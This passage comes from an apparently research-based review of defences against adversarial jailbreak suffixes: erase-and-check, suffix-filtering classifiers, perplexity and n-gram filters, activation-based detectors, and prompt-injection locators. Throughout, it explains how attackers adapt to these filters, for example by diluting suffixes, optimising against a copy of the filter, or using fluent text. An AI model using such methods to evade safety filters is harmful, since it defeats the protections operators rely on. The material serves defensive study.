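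With these precautions, the false-positive rate was about 3% for Llama 2 with d at 20, and about 2% for DistilBERT. At 2%, an operator would get about 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless prompts, compared with 40 for NVIDIA's prefix and suffix check, though NVIDIA used different prompts. The alarms also differ in meaning, because erase-and-check flags every harmful request that its filter recognises, with or without an affix. To find affixes in particular, an operator could look for prompts that the filter passes when they are whole but flags after part of the text is erased.

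The harmless prompts were an easy test. ChatGPT wrote them on subjects such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie, so few were likely to sound harmful. They were also short, averaging about 15 tokens with a maximum of 33. Erasing 20 tokens from a 15-token prompt leaves nothing, so the test gives little idea of how often erase-and-check would flag long prompts.

Guarantees of this kind usually come from a majority vote over many altered copies of the input, a method developed mainly for images. Kumar and colleagues calculated that a vote could never certify a suffix longer than half of d here, because most of the shortened texts would have to be recognisably harmful. Erase-and-check can flag a prompt when just one shortened text is labelled harmful, because its guarantee covers only harmful prompts. It doesn't protect harmless prompts from someone who wants them flagged, but Kumar and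 colleagues argue that users have little reason to attempt that.

### Affixes in other places

Erasing tokens from the end can't remove only a prefix or a string in the middle of the request. For these cases, Kumar and colleagues proposed an insertion mode, which tries erasing every unbroken run of up to d tokens. In the most general mode, infusion, the attacker may scatter single tokens through the request, so the procedure has to try erasing every combination of up to d tokens. The guarantee holds in all three modes because one of the erasures restores the original request.

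The number of texts to check grows very quickly. The counts below are for a 40-token prompt, half of it adversarial, with d set to 20.

| Mode | What it erases | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| Insertion | Any unbroken run of 1 to 20 tokens | 611 |
| Infusion | Any combination of 1 to 20 tokens | About 620 billion |

Kumar and colleagues measured running times on a data-centre GPU. DistilBERT was up to 20 times as fast as Llama 2 in suffix mode and up to 40 times as fast in insertion mode, where Llama 2 became too slow and inaccurate when erasing more than 12 tokens. DistilBERT took about 0.3 seconds per prompt in insertion mode and labelled 118 of 120 harmless prompts correctly (98.3%).

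Raising d from 10 to 30 barely changed the time in insertion mode, probably because the prompts were too short to allow many more erasures. A 14-token prompt has only 105 unbroken runs of tokens, so the 40-token prompt in the table would take about six times as long.

In infusion mode, the time rose from 0.32 seconds for 2 scattered tokens to 4.59 seconds for 4 and 28.11 seconds for 6. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, and included the mode to show that the method could be extended. They also extended insertion mode to several separate strings, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of strings.

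### Faster versions without the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also tested three shortcuts that check far fewer texts. They measured how well the shortcuts detected harmful requests with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens that they had optimised to fool the DistilBERT filter.

| Version | What it checks | Attacks detected | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | A random 30% of the erasures in suffix mode | Over 90% | Under 0.03 s |
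| GreedyEC | Nine rounds, each removing the token whose loss makes the text look most harmful | Over 94% | Under 0.06 s |
| GradEC | Combinations of tokens chosen with the filter's gradients, over 100 steps | 76% | Under 0.4 s |

RandEC detects more attacks than the proof alone implies. For a 20-token suffix, only one of the 20 erasures restores the bare request, and a random 30% sample includes that erasure 30% of the time. Since RandEC caught over 90% of the attacks, the filter must often have flagged the request with part of the suffix still attached. This fits the earlier finding that GCG suffixes depend on their specific tokens.

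GreedyEC requires no assumption about where the affix is, so it suits an operator who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. It searches for the most harmful reading of a prompt, but it wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.

The suffixes in these tests targeted the filter's label for the whole prompt. An attacker who knew about the erasures could look for a suffix that still fools the filter after part of it is erased. Such a suffix couldn't defeat the full procedure, but it might defeat the shortcuts, which have no guarantee.

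### Adversarial Suffix Filtering

Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, took a cheaper approach. Their filter tries to recognise the suffix directly and cut it out once, then passes the rest of the prompt to the chatbot. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation model called Segment any Text splits the prompt into pieces of roughly a sentence each. It doesn't depend on punctuation, which is often missing or misplaced in adversarial suffixes.
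2. A classifier labels each piece as ordinary or adversarial. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model that uses the words on both sides of each word to interpret it.
3. Two rules correct likely mistakes. If the classifier has flagged a single piece between two ordinary ones, the first rule clears it, which smooths the sequence of labels. The second clears pieces that consist only of the word "question" or "answer".
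4. The filter deletes the pieces that are still flagged and joins up the rest. Alternatively, an operator can set it to raise a warning.

The smoothing rule assumes that real suffixes come at the end of the prompt, so it would also clear an adversarial string that formed a single piece in the middle. The filter therefore can't replace erase-and-check's insertion mode.

For training, Khachaturov and Mullins collected 419,429 different suffixes from GCG and from two versions of AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write suffixes like GCG's. They attached each suffix to a random harmless instruction from a set of 52,000, split the result into pieces with the segmentation model, and labelled a piece as adversarial if it contained any of the suffix.

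The classifier labelled pieces with an F1 of 98.4% on held-out suffixes and instructions. These suffixes came from the same sources as the training suffixes, so the score mainly measures how well the classifier recognises suffixes like those it was trained on.

### What happened to the attacks

Khachaturov and Mullins then used AmpleGCG to generate 20 suffixes for each harmful request in AdvBench and in MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions. They counted an attack as successful if a separate classifier judged that at least one of the 20 suffixes had worked.

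| Model | Suffixes from | Attack success without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | AmpleGCG-plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, attack success is below 4% with the filter, but the GPT-3.5 result is more than four times that.

Counting the best of 20 attempts is a demanding but realistic measure, since an attacker can usually try again. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the GPT-3.5 figures would mean that the success rate per attempt fell from about 12% to 0.9%. A filter that stops more than nine in ten of the suffixes that would have worked can still let a persistent attacker through fairly often.

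In one GPT-3.5 failure, the segmentation model left the first two words of the suffix attached to the request. Those words read like a natural end to the sentence and were enough to get an answer. Khachaturov and Mullins attribute this to poor safety training in GPT-3.5. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-3.5 answered only 2.7% of the requests without a suffix, so leftover pieces of suffixes probably contributed to the 16.9%.

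The filter removed 76.4% of the suffixes completely and left the original request intact. In 2.9% of cases it deleted the whole prompt, either because the classifier mistook the request for a suffix too or because the segmentation model failed to separate the two. In the remaining 21% or so, it did neither. Attack success on Llama-2 still fell by over 95%, so a damaged suffix usually didn't work there.

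When this filter removes exactly the adversarial text, the chatbot receives a plainly harmful request and has to rely on its own safety training to refuse it, whereas erase-and-check would flag the request. Khachaturov and Mullins left Vicuna out of their tests because it answered 53.5% of the harmful requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing has the same weakness, as Jain and colleagues found with Alpaca.

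### Repetition and harmless tasks

Khachaturov and Mullins also tested two methods that get past perplexity filters by repeating parts of the prompt, which lowers its average perplexity. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, the filter cut one method's success rate from 80% to 18% and the other's from 78% to 16%. On GPT-4, each method worked on one request in 50 without the filter and on none with it.

The success rates on GPT-3.5 are close to the 16.9% for ordinary suffixes, so repetition gave the attacker little or no advantage. This makes sense because the classifier labels one piece at a time, and repeating the request doesn't change what the suffix looks like. But these methods were designed to defeat perplexity filters, and Khachaturov and Mullins did not test an adaptive attack meant to fool their own classifier.

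To measure the effect on harmless use, they ran standard tests with and without the filter. The table gives the change in score.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.5% | −0.5% | +0.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.6% | +0.8% | −1.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | −0.3% | −0.2% | Not tested |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | −3.0% | −3.4% | Not tested |
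| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | −3.9% | −5.1% | Not tested |

Khachaturov and Mullins describe the effect as minimal, which is fair for the first three tests. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell 3% to 5%, perhaps because these tests use incomplete texts that look odd on their own and can't be solved if a piece is missing. Khachaturov and Mullins don't report how many harmless prompts lost some text, so their method's false-positive rate can't be compared with those of the perplexity filters. Such errors are also hard to notice, because the user still gets an answer, but to a slightly different question.

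The filter takes little compute. Its two models have 387 million parameters in total and need 1.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, and it processes each prompt only once. Khachaturov and Mullins criticise erase-and-check for running the protected model many times, but Kumar and colleagues used a separate filter instead, and DistilBERT is a small model.

### What the classifier learns

The classifier receives each piece without the rest of the prompt, so it cannot detect whether the piece belongs there. It would give the earlier sentence about the last ferry the same score after a request for a dinner menu as after a question about island timetables.

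It therefore learns what adversarial suffixes look like, which makes it a measure of oddness rather than of irrelevance to the request. Training on real suffixes may make it better than perplexity at telling GCG's output from unusual but harmless text, though Khachaturov and Mullins did not compare the two on the same prompts.

Their case that the method should work also depends on how the suffixes look. If a language model can learn to write effective suffixes, they argue, the suffixes must follow a pattern that another model can learn to detect. AmpleGCG's success supports this for suffixes like GCG's. A different search could produce suffixes with a different pattern, and the classifier would then need new training data.

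### Relevance to the answer

Some detectors do use the word "relevance", but for something else. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, flag prompts that make the model unsure of its own answer. Their detector, SENTRY, lets the model generate ten tokens and looks for signs of a refusal. If there are none, it calculates a score called TokenSAR from the answer x₁ … xₙ to the prompt y:

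TokenSAR = Σ −log p(xᵢ | y, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · R(xᵢ)

TokenSAR is the average surprise of the answer tokens, weighted by each token's relevance, R. A token's relevance depends on how much the meaning of its sentence changes when the token is removed, and the relevances add up to 1.

Suppose the answer is "Boil the eggs", whose words have surprises of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.9 and relevances of 0.375, 0.025 and 0.6. TokenSAR is then 1.5 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 0.025 + 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 1.11, while the plain average is 0.83. The predictable word "the" lowers the plain average but hardly affects TokenSAR.

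In SENTRY, relevance means the relevance of an answer token to the answer. SENTRY calculates this without using the prompt and doesn't try to find an affix or compare one with the request.

Rubenbauer and colleagues compared the weighting with an unweighted average on seven models. The weighting gave a higher F1 on five of them, the same F1 on Llama 2 and a lower one on Vicuna. On Llama 3 8B, it raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.84. The attacks combined techniques such as personas, inserted words and instructions not to refuse, so the results don't show how well SENTRY would detect a GCG suffix.

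False alarms are a serious problem for SENTRY. Its threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores of harmless prompts, so a quarter of those prompts exceed it. For Llama 3 8B, 50 harmless prompts gave a threshold of 0.21. In a sample of 2,000 harmless prompts, the middle half of the scores averaged 0.24, so the same threshold would probably have flagged more than half of the prompts. A threshold of 0.34, the 75th percentile of the larger sample, would miss about a quarter of the attacks and still flag a quarter of the harmless prompts.

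Other defences decide which parts of the prompt matter. The method in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024) trains a small model to keep the prompt tokens that carry the most information about the expected answer, and perturbs the others. *SecurityLingua* (2025) compresses the prompt by dropping its least important tokens, so that the intention behind it becomes clearer. Both could remove an irrelevant affix in practice, but neither calculates whether the affix fits the request. The first measures relevance to an answer, and the second measures importance in the prompt.

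### Scoring the fit directly

No published detector of adversarial affixes appears to directly score how well an affix fits the request. The closest methods are defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant processes, such as a web page or a product review.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, locate the injected text so that an operator can cut it out. Their method splits the material into segments and uses a trained detector to find those that contain instructions. An injection often includes further text for the instructions to work on, which the detector tends to miss. To find this text, they calculate a contextual inconsistency score. If c is the text before a suspect passage x, and r is the text after it, then

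score(x) = log p(r | c) − log p(r | c, x)

Suppose r has a total surprise of 20 when it directly follows c, and 26 when x comes between them. The score is −20 − (−26) = 6. A positive score means the passage makes the following text harder to predict.

This is the negative of the pointwise mutual information between x and r, given c, so it measures irrelevance in the sense used earlier. GPT-2 is enough to calculate it. For a text of 76 words, this step took 0.1 seconds of the method's 10.

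Jia and colleagues tested the method with and without this step, using an overlap score that is 1 when the located text matches the injected text exactly. The step raised the score from 0.89 to 0.97 for injections at the end of the material, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for injections at random positions.

They also tested two adaptive attacks on the step. One put the injected instructions after the text they referred to, and the other mixed some of the genuine material into the injection so that it fitted better. The overlap fell to 0.87 and 0.86. Before the cut, the attacks averaged 0.35 and 0.38 on the attacker's task, compared with 0.50 for the unadapted attack. After the cut, their average was 0.09. An attacker can therefore make an injection fit better, but in this test doing so made the attack less effective and didn't prevent the cut.

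Turning this score into a detector of adversarial affixes would take some work. Jia and colleagues apply it only to material that a detector has already flagged, and they accept a cut only if the detector labels the remaining text clean. They therefore give no false-positive rate for the score alone, and a harmless digression could well score positive. The score also requires text after the suspect passage. Nothing follows a suffix, so a detector would have to estimate the suffix's PMI with the request as described earlier.

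*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) uses a language model to identify the tasks in a prompt and how they relate to the task the operator intended. An unrelated task counts as an injection, however the attacker words it. The paper reports far fewer missed attacks than with earlier defences, but slightly more false alarms than with the best of them.

This works best when the operator has set a narrow task, such as translation. A general chatbot has no such task to compare the input with, because the request itself comes from the attacker. Many GCG suffixes might also pass as part of the request because, if Ji and colleagues interpreted them correctly, they often amount to an instruction about format or tone rather than a separate task.

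Harmless instructions are a problem for all of these methods. According to *AlignSentinel* (2026), existing injection detectors typically treat any instruction in the input as malicious. Its own detector uses the model's attention between the input and the higher-priority prompt to sort inputs into three classes: instructions that agree with that prompt, instructions that conflict with it, and text with no instructions. A detector of adversarial prefixes and suffixes would need to make a similar distinction to let through additions like "Please answer in French".

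Erase-and-check avoids this problem by testing for harm instead of fit. A fit score could reduce the number of checks by suggesting where to cut, so that the filter would check only the whole prompt and the part before the cut. However, this would give up the guarantee, since an attacker could try to write a suffix that fits the request well enough to hide where to cut.

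## What adaptation costs the attacker

An attacker who knows that a filter measures perplexity can change the prompt to lower its score. Some changes weaken the attack or require more computation, while others have almost no drawback for the attacker.

### Ways to lower the score

A fluent affix breaks the assumption that adversarial text is improbable. Each of its tokens has low surprise, so even a windowed filter gives it a low score. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity filter whose threshold flagged 10% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The filter caught every GCG prompt on three open models, but against AutoDAN, which produces readable text, it caught 67% on Llama 3.1, 33% on Qwen 2.5 and none on Mistral. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports that jailbreaks with no affix can do even better.

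An attacker can dilute the gibberish by leaving the suffix as it is and surrounding it with predictable text, so that the gibberish no longer makes up enough of the prompt to raise the prompt's average perplexity. Repetition also lowers the average, though it gave attackers little or no advantage against the suffix filter of Khachaturov and Mullins.

An attacker with a copy of the filter can also discard every candidate affix it would flag. This breaks the assumption that the search ignores the filter. The surviving affix may still be gibberish, since it only has to score just below the threshold.

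### A perplexity limit for every attack

In a 2023 adaptive test, Jain and colleagues found it hard to create prompts that had low perplexity and still worked as attacks, but they tried only one search method. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* tests whether this holds more widely. It counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes a perplexity filter and the model gives a harmful answer. The researchers compared five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection.

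An N-gram model predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it, using counts from a large body of text. The researchers used N = 2, known as a bigram model, and counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. If token v occurs C(v) times, the pair v w occurs C(v, w) times, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

P(w | v) = (C(v, w) + 1) / (C(v) + V)

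The added 1 gives pairs that never occur in the data a tiny probability instead of zero. The filter computes perplexity over every window of 8 tokens w₁ … w₈, which contains 7 pairs:

PPL = [ Π 1 / P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁) ]^(1/7)

where the product runs over the 7 pairs. The filter rejects a prompt if any window has a perplexity of 38,276 or more.

Suppose an ordinary pair of tokens has a probability of one in a thousand. If a token occurs a billion times in the data, a pair that starts with it but never occurs in the data has a probability of about one in a billion. We can use these probabilities to calculate a window's score.

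| Unseen pairs in the window | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Passes |
| 1 | 10^(27/7) ≈ 7,200 | Passes |
| 2 | 10^(33/7) ≈ 51,800 | Rejected |

The filter therefore allows one odd pair but not a run of them. Bigram perplexities are much higher than those from a neural language model, because it is hard to predict a token from only the one before it.

The researchers preferred counts to a neural model for several reasons. The filter scores every attack the same way, whichever chatbot it targets, and anyone can look up which pairs raised the score. It needs only a table of counts and no graphics processor. It also contains no neural network that adversarial input could fool.

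The researchers' main reason for favoring a check that takes little computing time is that it lets them run a thorough attack. If checking each candidate requires a large model, an attack may fail in a test because the researchers ran out of computing time, which makes the filter look stronger than it is.

### The threshold

To set the threshold, the researchers scored ten million windows of text that they had left out of the counts, and chose the value that let 99.9% of the windows through. All 95 GCG suffixes in a separate sample scored above this threshold. The filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of about 27,600 everyday instructions, but these averaged only about 30 tokens, and it would probably flag longer prompts more often.

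The filter is much less suitable for some other languages. The researchers translated the 300 HarmBench requests, with no affix attached, and counted how many the filter rejected:

| Language | Rejected |
|---|---|
| English (original) | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Korean | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* describes this as good generalisation on average, but that is too favourable, because a live filter that rejected over a third of French prompts would be unusable in France. The low figures for Chinese and Korean may come from the tokenizer, which could be splitting these scripts into small pieces that often occur together.

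### Comparing attacks at equal computing cost

Attacks differ widely in how much computing they use, so the researchers plotted each attack's success rate against the total number of arithmetic operations spent on it. They estimated the cost of running a model as

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

and the cost of calculating gradients as twice that again. A 7-billion-parameter model that processes 100 tokens thus needs about 1.4 trillion operations, and the gradients need another 2.8 trillion. The total includes any helper models that the attack uses, such as one that judges the answers.

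The measure does not count the work of writing anything in advance. This favours AutoDAN and PRS, which combines a suffix found by random search with a human-written template. The other two attacks were BEAST, which builds a fluent suffix, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request.

At the same amount of compute, the filter lowered the success of adapted attacks on all the safety-trained models. The next table gives success rates averaged over all ten models, after each attack reached its own stopping point.

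| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

(The paper prints an average of 9% for unchanged GCG with the filter, but its figures for the ten models average 0.9%.)

The filter stopped nearly all the unchanged GCG and PRS attacks, just as earlier perplexity filters had stopped GCG. After adaptation, GCG lost only about a seventh of its successes to the perplexity limit, and PRS lost less than a tenth. Both still did better on average against this filter than the three attacks that produce readable text from the start.

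The cost of adaptation varied between models.

| Model | GCG, no filter | GCG, adapted | PRS, no filter | PRS, adapted | AutoDAN, no filter | AutoDAN, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 24% | 82% | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28% | 19% | 96% | 91% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 8% | 95% | 80% | 4% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 7% | 97% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1% | 0% | 95% | 81% | 3% | 1% |
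| Llama 3.2 3B | 24% | 22% | 94% | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Gemma 7B | 14% | 14% | 46% | 45% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 30% | 94% | 91% | 61% | 50% |
| Starling 7B | 61% | 56% | 96% | 96% | 69% | 64% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70% | 60% | 98% | 95% | 67% | 55% |

The success rates of BEAST and PAIR changed by no more than 4 percentage points on any model. The filter was most effective on Llama 2 7B, where GCG lost a third of its successes and PRS lost almost a quarter. On Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, PRS lost almost none. Gemma 7B resisted PRS better than any other model because it often started with the compliant opening and then refused.

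GCG gives the clearest evidence about affixes. PRS places the request and suffix inside the same template with and without the filter, so some of its success may come from the template. A template in ordinary language passes a perplexity filter easily, so an attacker loses nothing by keeping it.

The success rates depend on a judge model, which the researchers checked against 2,000 answers labelled by hand. It missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 4% of the other answers as successful. Since the researchers used the same judge with and without the filter, these errors should affect the comparison less than the individual rates.

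### Which word pairs the attacks used

The filter works with counts, so the researchers could check which pairs each successful attack used and where in the data those pairs came from. Adaptation cut the share of pairs that never occurred in the data from 53.4% to 0.5% for PRS attacks on Llama 2 7B, and from 10.2% to 0.6% for GCG attacks on the same model.

On Llama 3.1 8B, only 3.6% of the pairs in PRS attacks were unseen even before adaptation, which helps explain why the filter hindered PRS so little there. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may have included gibberish attacks and made it less sensitive to them.

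The adapted attacks mostly replaced unseen pairs with pairs that occur but are rare in general writing. On Llama 2 7B, adapted GCG used pairs from Reddit much more often than their share of the data, and pairs from code less often, while adapted PRS stayed close to the overall mix. But on most of the models examined, both attacks relied heavily on code. The Reddit result is uncertain because an appendix to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* lists GCG on Llama 2 7B among the cases that closely match the overall mix.

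Harmless users also paste code and Reddit posts into chatbots, so an operator who tightened the filter against these pairs would reject more of those users' prompts.

The adapted suffixes were far from readable. The median bigram perplexity of PRS attacks on Llama 2 7B fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. When Llama 2 scored the prompts in 8-token windows, the median perplexity fell from 784,487 to 56,338, which is still extremely high. A filter based on a neural model might therefore catch many suffixes that pass the bigram filter.

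### Evading a neural filter

The researchers tested that possibility by adapting PRS to a windowed filter that used Llama 2 7B's own probabilities. They used the first 50 requests and set both filters to pass 99.9% of the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval. The last column assumes a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Filter | Attack success | Median operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
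| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6 minutes |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes |
| Windowed neural perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes |

The prompts that passed the windowed neural filter also passed one that scored the whole prompt. Each of these filters stopped nearly a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The search needed about seven times as much computation with the neural filter as with no filter, but the neural filter reduced its success no more than the bigram filter did.

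The researchers conclude that neural perplexity gives a false sense of security because it mainly increases the computing needed to find an attack. Jain and colleagues had argued that this increase is itself a useful defence. A sevenfold increase might deter someone who needs a new suffix for every request, but 39 minutes of computing is little protection against a determined attacker, and would matter even less if one suffix worked on many requests.

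A stricter threshold had a much larger effect. When the researchers set the bigram filter to reject 5% of harmless text instead of 0.1%, PRS rarely exceeded 25% success on Llama 2 7B. The operator can therefore make adaptation harder, but only by accepting many more false alarms.

### The Purple Problem

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested defences on the deliberately simple task of stopping a model from writing the word "purple". They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that mention the word, then fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter chat models to answer without it. The fine-tuned models avoided the word on all 285 test questions, but at most 3.5% of the time with GCG suffixes added.

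The researchers then put a perplexity filter in front of the models and set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any ordinary test question. The table shows the share of prompts for which the filter and the model together prevented the word from appearing.

| Model | Ordinary questions | With GCG suffixes | With adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
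| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 100% | 24.2% |

The filter separated ordinary GCG prompts from ordinary questions perfectly. The attackers then diluted the suffix with predictable text, and almost all the adapted prompts scored lower than any ordinary question. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a threshold low enough to catch most of the attacks would also flag every ordinary question. The 24.2% for Llama-2-chat probably reflects cases where the added text stopped the suffix from working, since the filter would have flagged so few of the adapted prompts.

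Kim and colleagues spent an average of 12 hours on a data-centre GPU finding each suffix. Diluting the suffix made the attack longer but required no further search.

Their conclusion that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop these prompts is too strong. The adapted prompts were long and unusually predictable, and NVIDIA's length check flags that combination, though it also flags many harmless prompts. A windowed filter should also do better than the only filter the researchers tested, which averages perplexity over the whole prompt.

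Paraphrasing failed in a similar way. It stopped at least 99.6% of the ordinary GCG prompts, but only 10% to 38% of prompts designed to survive the paraphrase.

### Why a single word makes a strong test

A defence against harmful answers can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it does not enforce that definition. Most tests don't separate these two causes. The "purple" definition is exact, so any failure must come from enforcement. The researchers also don't need a judge model, whose mistakes could make a defence look better or worse than it is.

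The task is solvable, because a program could search each answer for the word and withhold any answer that contains it. An input filter that fails at this task is unlikely to do better when the forbidden content is harder to define. According to Kim and colleagues, input filters are weak because they judge a feature of the prompt, such as its perplexity, that attackers can change while still getting the forbidden output.

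But the simple task also makes it easy for the attacker to succeed. The word "purple" can appear anywhere in the answer, even if the rest is useless, whereas a harmful answer has to be relevant, detailed and reasonably accurate. Changes made to evade the filter could damage a prompt too much to get a harmful answer but still produce "purple". The test therefore shows that attackers can get past an averaging filter, but not how much real harm they could do afterward. The researchers call the setting synthetic.

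### When evasion spoils the attack

Hu and colleagues report a case in which evading the detector seems to have ruined most attacks. Their detector, SALO, uses the model's activations instead of the prompt's perplexity. To find which activations matter, they paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, such as one about making a bomb with one about making a cake, and copied activations from the harmful prompt's run into the harmless one's. The copied activations most often caused a refusal when they came from the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. They call the pattern across layers and tokens a refusal trajectory.

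A model's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a suffix cannot change the activations on the request before it. The suffix can suppress the refusal at the end of the prompt, but earlier signs of refusal remain. SALO, a small neural network trained to detect these signs, caught between 85% and 97% of GCG prompts on three models, even though known jailbreaks had been removed from its roughly 5,500 training prompts. At the threshold used, it also flagged 10% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and only operators with access to the model's activations can use it.

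For the adaptive test, the researchers gave the attacker full access to SALO. For 70 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, they searched for suffixes that would both produce a compliant answer and lower SALO's score. The counts in brackets were calculated from the percentages.

| Result | Ordinary GCG | Adapted GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 98.6% (69) | 84.3% (59) |
| Harmful answer | 25.7% (18) | 7.0% (5) |
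| Harmful answer and not detected | 1.4% (1) | 1.4% (1) |

Adaptation raised the number of undetected prompts from 1 to 11, but only one of the 11 produced a harmful answer. That prompt requested a review of a product the writer had never used, which is dishonest but poses little danger. Another was a request about manipulating financial markets, which the model answered as if it were a confused question about programming. Hu and colleagues call this semantic collapse. The suffix hides the harmful intent from the detector by obscuring it from the model too.

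The last row of the table, the share of attempts that both evaded SALO and succeeded, matters most to an operator. When the attacker adapted, SALO's detection rate and the attack success rate both fell, but this share stayed the same.

This evidence is promising but limited. One success in 70 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 8%. The search ran for only 50 steps, a tenth of the number Jain and colleagues used, and gave much more weight to evading detection than to getting a harmful answer. An attacker who balanced the two goals differently, or searched for longer, might have done better.

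The explanation is also incomplete. If a suffix can't change the activations in the request, it must lower SALO's score in some other way. SALO combines the strongest match for each of its learned patterns, wherever in the prompt it occurs. A suffix can't remove a match in the request, but it could lower the score by adding matches to patterns that indicate a harmless prompt. An attacker might be able to do that and still have the model respond to the request.

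### What determines the trade-off

Evading a detector should weaken an attack most when the detector measures something the attack needs. A model has to process what a request is about to give a useful harmful answer, so an attacker cannot easily hide the request's meaning and still get that answer. High perplexity, by contrast, is a by-product of the search for a suffix. An attacker who avoids high perplexity loses some effective suffixes but can look for others.

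How many suffixes an attacker finds that pass the filter depends on the search method. In 2023, Jain and colleagues made low perplexity one of the goals of their search, which left the suffixes much weaker. The other study discarded only the candidates that failed the filter, so its search did not push the rest to be more readable than necessary. The two studies also used different models and judges, so the search method may not explain the whole difference in attack strength, but stronger attacks than those of 2023 were clearly possible.

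The trade-off largely disappears when the attacker can change the score without changing the suffix. For example, if a filter averages over the whole prompt, the attacker can dilute the suffix by adding ordinary text. If the filter scores short windows instead, the attacker has to find a different suffix. The threshold then determines how hard that search is and how many harmless users the filter blocks.

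## Finding where a fluent suffix begins

A perplexity filter gives a single score to a whole prompt or window. Some detectors work token by token instead, so an operator can inspect the suspicious part or cut it out. An early detector of this kind relied on the suffix being gibberish. A later one, CPD Online, looks for a lasting change in the model's uncertainty, which can appear even when the suffix is fluent.

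### Labels that depend on their neighbours

One surprising token is weak evidence of an attack. Ordinary text contains names and rare words, and a gibberish suffix contains some predictable tokens. But the surprising tokens in a suffix are close together. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, built a detector on this observation. (They are a different team from the one behind SALO.)

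Their method gives each token xᵢ a label cᵢ, which is 1 for adversarial and 0 for ordinary. It chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ [ (1 − cᵢ) · (−log p₀(xᵢ)) + cᵢ · (−log p₁) ] + λ · Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ · Σ cᵢ

Labeling a token ordinary adds a penalty equal to its surprise, which the method calculates from the language model's probability p₀. Labeling it adversarial adds a fixed penalty, because the researchers assume that an attacker picks every printable token with the same probability p₁. The method adds another penalty, λ, each time the label changes from one token to the next. The last term, μ, raises or lowers the penalty for every token labeled adversarial.

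In this example with invented numbers, the penalty for an adversarial token is 8 nats, λ is 6 and μ is 0. The prompt contains one rare word with a surprise of 13 and ends with six suffix tokens, whose surprises are 12, 11, 3, 13, 12 and 11.

| Possible change | Saving | Cost of label changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the rare word adversarial | 13 − 8 = 5 | 2 × 6 = 12 | It stays ordinary |
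| Label the six suffix tokens adversarial | 62 − 48 = 14 | 1 × 6 = 6 | They become adversarial |
| Then label the predictable suffix token ordinary | 8 − 3 = 5 | 2 × 6 = 12 | It stays adversarial |

The penalty prevents both mistakes that a token-by-token threshold would make here. If λ were 0, the method would judge each token by itself. If λ were extremely large, the method would give every token the same label and become a plain perplexity filter.

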